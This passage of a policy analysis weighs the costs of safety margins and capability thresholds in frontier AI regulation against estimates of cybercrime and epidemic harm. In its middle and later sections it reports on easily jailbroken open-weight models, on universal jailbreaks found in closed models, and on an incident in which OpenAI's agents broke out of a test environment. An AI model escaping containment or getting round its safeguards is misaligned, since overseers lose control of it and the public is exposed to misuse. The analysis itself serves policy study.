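Supporters of thresholds like these usually reply that they spare small firms. Provos accepts that a start-up can experiment freely below the line, but says the rules would apply to it just as it became a serious competitor. The spending test could also cover a laboratory that has no revenue yet. Anthropic proposes to replace the compute threshold with a capability test as training gets cheaper, a change Provos expects to bring in more firms over time.

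Paperwork and testing requirements can't do much to protect incumbents from a challenger that spends $1 billion a year on research. If they cost $5 million a year, they would take up 0.5% of that budget. The power to block a release could protect incumbents more, because an incumbent whose new model is held back for two months still has its older models to sell, while a challenger with a single product may have nothing. The argument that regulation protects incumbents is therefore strong against rules that can delay a release but weak against reporting rules like SB 53.

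Whether a margin favours incumbents also depends on its width. Suppose the threshold is 100, the leading developer's model scores 95 and a challenger's scores 82. A 15-point margin burdens only the leader, which helps the challenger because it can release its model without the filters the leader must use. A 25-point margin burdens both, and if the cost is fixed, it weighs more heavily on the challenger. Widening a margin mainly adds models behind the frontier, which come disproportionately from smaller or newer developers. Large companies that want protection from competition would therefore have a reason to favour wide margins. A wide margin may still be justified, since a company can profit from a rule that also prevents harm.

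Provos also objects that, under exemptions, two equally capable models could face different rules because one came from a larger company. Extending the rule to every capable model would remove the inconsistency, but the rule would still not reach foreign open weights.

### Regulating large companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to companies based on how much they spend, for example by covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research. They estimate that five to ten American firms develop frontier systems, so regulators with little technical staff could concentrate on those few. Ball wrote the paper before he joined the White House's science and technology office.

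They doubt that a threshold based on models can stay accurate. A fixed compute threshold covers more and more ordinary models as computation gets cheaper. It is also hard to define, because regulators would have to decide whether to count failed training runs or the computation used to generate training data. A threshold based on dangerous capabilities would give developers a "perverse" incentive to avoid looking for them. A company over a spending threshold doesn't have this incentive, because it is covered regardless of its test results.

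Under their approach, a company would report at regular intervals on dangerous capabilities in any of its models, so nobody would have to decide when a modified model counts as new. The duty to report wouldn't depend on the margin. A large company would report on harmless and dangerous models alike, and the margin's width would matter only for safeguards and restrictions on release. The rule wouldn't apply to small firms, so it couldn't over-include their models.

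Exempting smaller developers means missing more models that should be regulated. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread to firms well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer for that case. The legislature similarly acknowledges in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. This could happen soon, since open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones at hacking.

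In the California expert report, Bommasani and colleagues call general thresholds based on company size undesirable for a related reason. They cite DeepSeek as proof that a small organisation can build a highly influential and potentially risky model. They add that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI can look small by measures such as number of employees, while a size threshold could catch a big company in another industry that is only trying out AI.

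SB 53 draws on the expert report but still uses a revenue threshold. It also requires a developer to have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it doesn't catch big companies in other industries. Ball and Ramakrishnan avoid the same problem by counting only spending on AI. Neither rule solves the DeepSeek problem, since both would exempt a small developer with a dangerous model from the heavier duties.

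Bommasani and colleagues also explain why small firms might prefer a compute or revenue threshold to a capability threshold. A developer can estimate its compute before training starts, but it can't know the model's test results until training ends. A firm with a limited budget could spend everything on training and only then learn that it must pay for an expensive evaluation. A wide safety margin makes this more likely for firms well behind the frontier.

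Bommasani and colleagues think compute thresholds may work best as a cheap first filter before closer scrutiny. Small developers could likewise get a short, publicly funded test instead of a full exemption. Suppose 40 small developers each release one capable model a year, and a limited outside review costs $100,000 per model, or $4 million a year in total. If the review catches half of the dangerous models and a missed one costs $2 billion, then, leaving aside the cost of false alarms, testing pays for itself when at least one model in 10,000 is dangerous, and the exemption is the better policy below that rate.

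## Forecasts of harm from missed models, and the break-even comparison

The worked examples have mostly assumed that a missed model costs $2 billion. Researchers who try to estimate the real loss pick one way of doing harm with a model, then multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance that each succeeds and the damage each success causes. Criminals were already doing damage before AI, so the researchers repeat the calculation for a world without the model and count only the difference.

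### Adding up cybercrime

In July 2026 Anterola and colleagues applied this method to hacking. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and divide it among ten kinds of attack. For password phishing, they assume 80 million attempts a year, 10% of which succeed and cost $10,000 each, for a total of $80 billion. They then suppose that the public can use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept from general release in April 2026. In that scenario, attackers make 20% more attempts and 12% of the extra ones succeed, which adds $19.2 billion in harm.

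| Type of attack | Yearly harm without AI | Harm that AI adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phishing, common malware, email fraud, ransomware against small firms | $260 billion | $49.7 billion |
| Break-ins at large companies | $150 billion | $18.0 billion |
| Attacks on hardened targets, software suppliers and critical infrastructure | $90 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

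The researchers guessed most of the inputs below the $500 billion total and fitted the ten rows to add up to it.

The $18 billion estimate for large companies is especially shaky. It assumes that AI-assisted break-ins succeed 60% of the time, because Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts. Anterola and colleagues also multiply the success rates of the attack's separate phases, which gives 8.4%, and they do not reconcile the two rates. At 8.4%, the estimate falls to $2.5 billion.

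The calculation also assumes that people who were already committing these crimes gain nothing from AI. If their success rates rose to the same levels as those of the new attempts, with phishing, for example, rising from 10% to 12% for everyone, that would add another $96.5 billion, more than the original total. But the model also leaves out defenders' use of AI. If better defences cancelled three quarters of the added harm from phishing, fraud and other mass-market crime, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

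How a developer releases the model matters more than any of this. Anterola and colleagues guess that publishing the weights would double the harm, to about $136 billion a year. Filters on a public service would cut it to $39 billion, and limiting access to vetted customers to $0.3 billion. To bring the harm below $1 billion a year, safeguards would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what an unrestricted public service gives them.

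### A line for hacking, and none for biology

Anterola and colleagues propose that every company start applying strict safeguards no later than when a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, with 100 million tokens per attempt. No model released before 2026 had completed the attack. GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. They justify the threshold by this jump from zero, not by their dollar figures, and add stricter levels above it for models that can attack hardened targets.

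To keep one lucky attempt from triggering the rule, the proposal requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the interval it uses (the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, method), a single success meets that requirement. A model with a true success rate of 5% on the attack would have a 40% chance of triggering the rule in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty. The number of attempts therefore acts as a safety margin, and the proposal doesn't specify it.

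A margin like the ones in the earlier examples would need a graded score. The average number of steps completed is one such score, but it can miss differences in how often models finish. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both averaged 22 steps, although Mythos Preview finished three times as often.

The dollar model implies that the threshold would not affect most of the harm. It estimates that an AI model that never completes the simulated attack still adds almost $50 billion a year through phishing and other crimes that need little skill, which is 73% of the total for Mythos Preview. Lowering the threshold slightly wouldn't affect this harm, and lowering it enough to do so would cover nearly every chatbot.

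Anterola and colleagues could not fill in any of the three inputs for biology. Sophisticated modern attacks are so rare that their yearly number is effectively zero, nobody has observed how often a complete attack succeeds, and the death toll is hypothetical. Biology also lacks the incident reports that can correct a wrong estimate in cybercrime.

The researchers divide a biological attack into six stages, from choosing a pathogen to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of success at each. They also allow for a choice of several routes at some stages. Because the chances are multiplied, the effect of an improvement depends on its size relative to the starting chance. Raising one stage from 80% to 100% makes the whole attack 1.25 times as likely to succeed, while raising another from 1% to 5% makes it five times as likely. Existing tests mostly measure planning, where models are already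 close to the maximum, and laboratory troubleshooting. There is no agreed test for the stages where attackers are most likely to fail.

Anthropic's own trials come closest to covering the whole chain. In them, Claude Opus 4 improved participants' plans by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the company's warning level of 2. Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall may be noise.

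Anterola and colleagues say that, once experts have estimated the missing stages, a biological threshold should apply when the 90th percentile of simulated outcomes shows a large enough increase in the chance of success, such as a doubling. If this means that a 10% chance of such an increase is enough to trigger the threshold, the cutoff formula implies that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Their threshold would therefore include a margin, and a regulator could openly debate its width.

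They don't estimate harm from AI that speeds up AI research. Their threshold for it is progress at five times the historical trend for at least three months, and they calculate that Mythos Preview reached 2.7 times. Without a loss estimate, nobody can run a break-even comparison for that threshold.

### From a laboratory skill to an epidemic

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025), who works at the research organisation GovAI, estimates the risk from one narrow biological scenario, in which a person or very small group makes a virus to start an epidemic. He drew on past attacks, interviews and a forecasting survey to estimate how many people have the relevant education, what share could make a virus, and what share the authorities would stop. He then estimated how many of the rest would try in a given year, how often an attempt would grow into an epidemic,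 and how many people would die.

His main scenario assumes that AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack, and that nobody adds further safeguards.

| | Baseline | With AI coaching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People able to engineer a virus | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% |
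| Yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

The number of capable people grows elevenfold but the risk grows only sevenfold, because Righetti thinks the newly capable people are less likely to attempt an attack than biologists with laboratory doctorates. He values the 12,000 additional deaths a year at about $100 billion, or roughly $8.3 million each.

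With AI coaching, his 90% interval runs from 0.15% to 13% for the yearly chance of an epidemic and from 1,200 to 305,000 for deaths a year. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their medians were somewhat lower, at a 0.6% yearly chance of an epidemic and 8,000 deaths a year.

The 14,000 deaths are also the midpoint of Righetti's range, but a comparison of costs needs the average, which is much higher when a few outcomes are far worse than the rest. Fitting a bell curve to the logarithm of his range gives an average of about 58,000 deaths a year, four times the midpoint. A cost-benefit calculation that uses the midpoint will therefore understate the loss his model implies.

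Righetti's $100 billion is the harm from a world where AI at this level is widely available without safeguards. A single missed model would cause that much only if no other model offered the same help.

### What forecasters expect

One survey of expert opinion on the subject is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters how likely it was that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median answers from the experts were:

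| Scenario | Yearly chance |
| --- | --- |
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with protections against jailbreaks and legally required screening of synthetic DNA orders | 0.4% |

The last two rows give the best available estimate of the benefit of safeguards, a cut of 0.85 percentage points in the yearly chance. Some of that cut would come from outside AI companies, because the estimate covers a package that would also require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. The institute describes the AI safeguards in the package as including a ban on releasing the weights of frontier models.

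The scenarios also don't isolate the effect of the capability they describe. If AI matches top virologists by early 2026, it is probably better at everything else too, and a forecaster considering that scenario will raise their risk estimate to account for all of those improvements.

Most of the forecasters also wrongly thought that AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Given that result, a literal reading of the survey implied a risk of about 1.5% for 2028, but a later group disagreed.

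*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They estimated the probability of an outbreak in 2028 that humans cause, by accident or on purpose, and that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, the same as the earlier baseline, even though this definition is slightly broader. Different people answered the two surveys, so the comparison is rough, but either the later group was unimpressed by a virology test that AI had already passed, or the earlier group had given it too much weight.

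In the later survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the chance at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more. The upper quartile is 200 times the lower quartile.

Parry and colleagues could also check their forecasters' accuracy, because the forecasters had predicted the outcome of the laboratory trial with novices before it was known. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with AI would complete the three core tasks, but only 5% did. Superforecasters came closest, with a median of 16%, and virologists were furthest off, at 40%.

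Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again. After seeing the trial's result, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their estimates also moved closer together, but they had seen one another's forecasts by then, so this may reflect conformity as well as better information.

The forecasters' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7% when they imagined a repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI group succeeded and only 5% of the other group did. The fivefold gain in laboratory success roughly doubled their estimate because making a virus is only one of the obstacles. They actually expected smaller gains, with 7% of the AI group succeeding in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

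### What happened when capable models went out without strong safeguards

GLM-5.2 offers a partial test of these forecasts, because anyone can download it and its safeguards are weak. CAISI (2026) assessed it within weeks of its release in June 2026 and judged it about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. GLM-5.2 helped develop working attacks on software and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models CAISI used for comparison. It resisted jailbreaks and hijacking somewhat better than other Chinese open-weight models, but anyone running it on their own computers can get around its safeguards.

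The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks set by SaferAI, a non-profit, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI couldn't finish its hacking test. CAISI did record some refusals, probably because its evaluation used different tasks. AISI similarly reports that safeguards on recent open-weight models in general barely interfered with its tests.

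All this is much better evidence of what criminals could get from the model than of what they have done with it. GuidePoint Security, which sells protection against such attacks, reports that within days of GLM-5.2's release, people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could adapt it for hacking. These discussions show interest but don't show that anyone has used the model to cause damage.

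Its successor, GLM-5.3, is more capable. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that it can build complete attacks by itself, as Mythos Preview could, and that simple techniques usually got past its safeguards. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. They acknowledge that defenders can use the same skills. Z.ai had delayed publishing the weights because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

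Not every strong open-weight model is this dangerous. The same article reports that American and British government testers tried Kimi K3 on 41 tasks that involve exploiting software flaws. It never achieved the most severe outcome, which is running code of its own choosing on the target. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 tasks. General ability evidently doesn't predict hacking ability well, so a margin based on general benchmarks could have over-included Kimi K3.

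GLM-5.3 could eventually provide a test of the cybercrime model. If Fasano and colleagues are right that it is comparable to Mythos Preview, Anterola and colleagues' figures imply that publishing it would raise global cybercrime costs by about 27%. Americans reported losses of $16.6 billion to the FBI in 2024, so a 27% rise would add about $4.5 billion a year. Reported losses change for other reasons too, but a much smaller increase would suggest that the cybercrime model overstates the harm.

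### Harm that a wider margin would not have prevented

A wider margin can prevent harm only from models it newly catches. Many of the incidents and dangers above would have been the same with any margin.

| Source of harm | Would a wider margin have helped? |
| --- | --- |
| Phishing and common fraud with AI help | No, because models far below any plausible red line can do it |
| Misuse of GLM-5.2 | Only if it applied to Z.ai, which published no safety framework for the model |
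| Jailbreaks of closed models | Only for a model that had no strict safeguards before |
| The Hugging Face break-in | Not if the margin governed release, because OpenAI's agents broke out of a test |
| A dangerous model that its developer clears after weak testing | Yes, if the developer obeys the rule and no equal model is available |

In the Hugging Face case, a margin that required stricter isolation during testing might have helped. But one of the models involved was more capable than anything OpenAI had released, so the company already had reason to test it carefully.

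Weak safeguards on closed models are a separate problem. The Next Web reports that the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards on almost any subject) in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Classifying more models as dangerous does little good if the resulting filters don't work, though the developer of a closed model can at least repair them.

The best evidence that restricting a model has prevented harm comes from Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic gave it only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable models became widely available about five months later. They don't estimate how much damage this averted, and they are Anthropic researchers reporting on their own company's programme. The benefit also didn't come from a safety margin, because Anthropic's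 policy had no formal threshold for hacking at the time and the model's measured abilities were already alarming.

The last row of the table shows the benefit of a wider margin. In the ten-model example, widening the margin from 9.2 to 16.7 points cut the expected number of missed models from 0.30 to 0.006. The forecasts can't be applied directly to a change like this because neither survey's published results cover margin width, so any figure needs extra assumptions.

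Suppose that AI companies account for half of the safeguard package's 0.85-point cut in the yearly chance of an epidemic, and DNA sellers for the rest. Suppose also that one dangerous model in ten would escape a narrow margin but not a wide one, and that each escape loses a proportional share of the benefit. Then the wider margin lowers the yearly chance by about 0.04 percentage points. Both assumptions are guesses, and the second matters more because it depends on how large and variable elicitation gaps in biology are.

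### The break-even comparison

The break-even reduction is the margin's yearly cost divided by the loss from the event it guards against. A margin that costs $500 million a year is expensive. In the earlier examples, that is the cost of two to six open-weight models each reaching users four months late.

| Loss from the event | Cut in yearly probability needed to justify $500 million a year |
| --- | --- |
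| $1 billion | 50 percentage points |
| $50 billion | 1 point |
| $830 billion (100,000 deaths at Righetti's value) | 0.06 points |
| $10 trillion | 0.005 points |

The first row uses a figure from SB 53, which defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The margin would have to prevent one event of that size every two years to break even. An event this small can justify only a cheap obligation, such as one that costs $1 million a year, which would break even by cutting the event's annual probability by 0.1 percentage points.

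Hacking causes many small losses, so the more useful break-even figure is the share of the yearly harm that a margin must prevent. On Anterola and colleagues' estimate of $67.9 billion in harm, a margin that costs $500 million must prevent 0.7%. But a margin near their threshold can affect only the break-ins at large companies, which account for $18 billion, so it must prevent 2.8% of that. If the lower success rate is right and the harm is $2.5 billion, the margin must prevent 20%, which would be hard when attackers can use GLM-5.3.

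For epidemics, whether the margin is worth its cost depends on the death toll. At the 0.04 percentage points guessed above, spending $500 million a year is justified only if the epidemic would cost about $1.2 trillion or more, which is around 140,000 deaths at Righetti's value per death. An epidemic at the survey's minimum of 100,000 deaths falls slightly short. For one that kills 2.5 million, as in Righetti's model, the expected benefit would be about 18 times the margin's cost.

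The forecasts of total risk matter almost as much. The next table shows what share of that risk the margin would have to remove to be worth $500 million a year, using the median and quartiles Parry and colleagues found before the trial's result came out.

| Forecast yearly risk | 100,000 deaths ($830 billion) | 2.5 million deaths ($21 trillion) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.005% (lower quartile) | Impossible | 48% |
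| 0.3% (median) | 20% | 0.8% |
| 1% (upper quartile) | 6% | 0.2% |

Forecasters whose risk estimates are in the lowest quarter should reject the margin unless epidemics would be enormous and the margin would remove half the risk, while those in the highest quarter should accept it if it would remove a few percent of the risk. The forecasts also include laboratory accidents and attacks without AI, which no margin can prevent, so the margin would have to remove a larger share of AI-related risk than the table shows.

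The break-even reduction depends less on the cost of the margin than on the size of the loss or the forecast risk. Repeating the evaluations for 20 more models a year costs about $20 million, and raising that to $500 million multiplies the break-even reduction by 25. The loss varies by a factor of 200 between the $50 billion and $10 trillion rows, and the forecast risk varies by the same factor between quartiles. But the weakest input is the share of the risk that a wider margin removes, since even the surveys of experts include no estimate of it.

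### Are the two costs estimated to the same standard?

Estimates of the costs of over-inclusion are less uncertain than estimates of the harm from missed models, though the gap is smaller than it first appears. Some of the costs have been measured directly, such as the 23.7% extra computation for Anthropic's first filters. Others, such as the loss from delaying an open-weight model, are as conjectural as the harm. The cost estimates could plausibly be off by perhaps a factor of ten, while estimates of the harm normally differ by a factor of a hundred.

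Many estimates on each side also come from people with a stake in the answer. Trade groups and critics of regulation produced several of the highest cost figures. Organisations that work on AI risk produced the harm models, and Anthropic's researchers have a commercial reason to emphasise the danger of a rival's free model. Outside review helps somewhat. Righetti published his reviewers' lower numbers beside his own, and the forecasting survey included generalists who don't work on biosecurity.

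Few published studies compare the costs of precaution with the harm it prevents in a single calculation. Acemoglu and Lensman's model does this for AI adoption as a whole, with parameters they describe as hugely uncertain. Righetti hopes his estimates will help decision-makers weigh the costs of safeguards against the benefits, but he doesn't estimate the costs. The Future Society compared compliance costs with what developers invest, not with the harm that compliance prevents.

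*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) makes a similar comparison for science policy, weighing the returns to science against the danger that new knowledge makes biological catastrophes more likely. Its forecasts come from a tournament with 170 participants, half of them superforecasters and half subject experts. The study treats these forecasts as the best available but warns that they may be wrong and that the two groups disagreed substantially. The same kind of analysis for frontier AI rules would face this difficulty too, because its estimate of harm would rest on the judgment of a few dozen people.

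Critics of wide margins conclude that speculative harms should not outweigh measured costs, and they have some good evidence. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the research on AI and biological weapons and found it immature and often speculative. The median forecasts in the later survey were that 12% of novices would succeed in the laboratory without AI and 27% with it, but the novices with AI did no better than those without it. Critics can also object that if a conjectured loss of $10 trillion justifies any restriction with a tiny chance of preventing it, the same reasoning can justify opposite policies, because withholding a model might delay a vaccine that would have stopped an epidemic.

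Defenders of wide margins reply that ignoring an uncertain loss amounts to forecasting a loss of zero. To reject a $500 million margin against a $10 trillion event, a critic has to believe that the margin would cut the yearly risk by less than 1 in 20,000. The trial of novices doesn't establish that, since it was too small to rule out a doubling of their success rate. The absence of an epidemic so far doesn't establish it either. Ten years without an epidemic would have a 90% chance of happening if the yearly risk were 1%, and a 98.5% chance if it were 0.15%, so such a decade would barely distinguish Righetti's two scenarios.

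The defenders' reply is strongest for cheap obligations. At $20 million a year, the break-even reduction for an epidemic with 100,000 deaths is about 0.0024 percentage points, so someone who accepts the median forecast of 0.3% need only believe that the margin removes 1/125 of the risk. The critics have a stronger case when the obligation is to withhold weights. At $500 million a year, the same person must believe that the margin removes a fifth of the total risk, including risk unrelated to AI, even though attackers may be able to download a similar model elsewhere.
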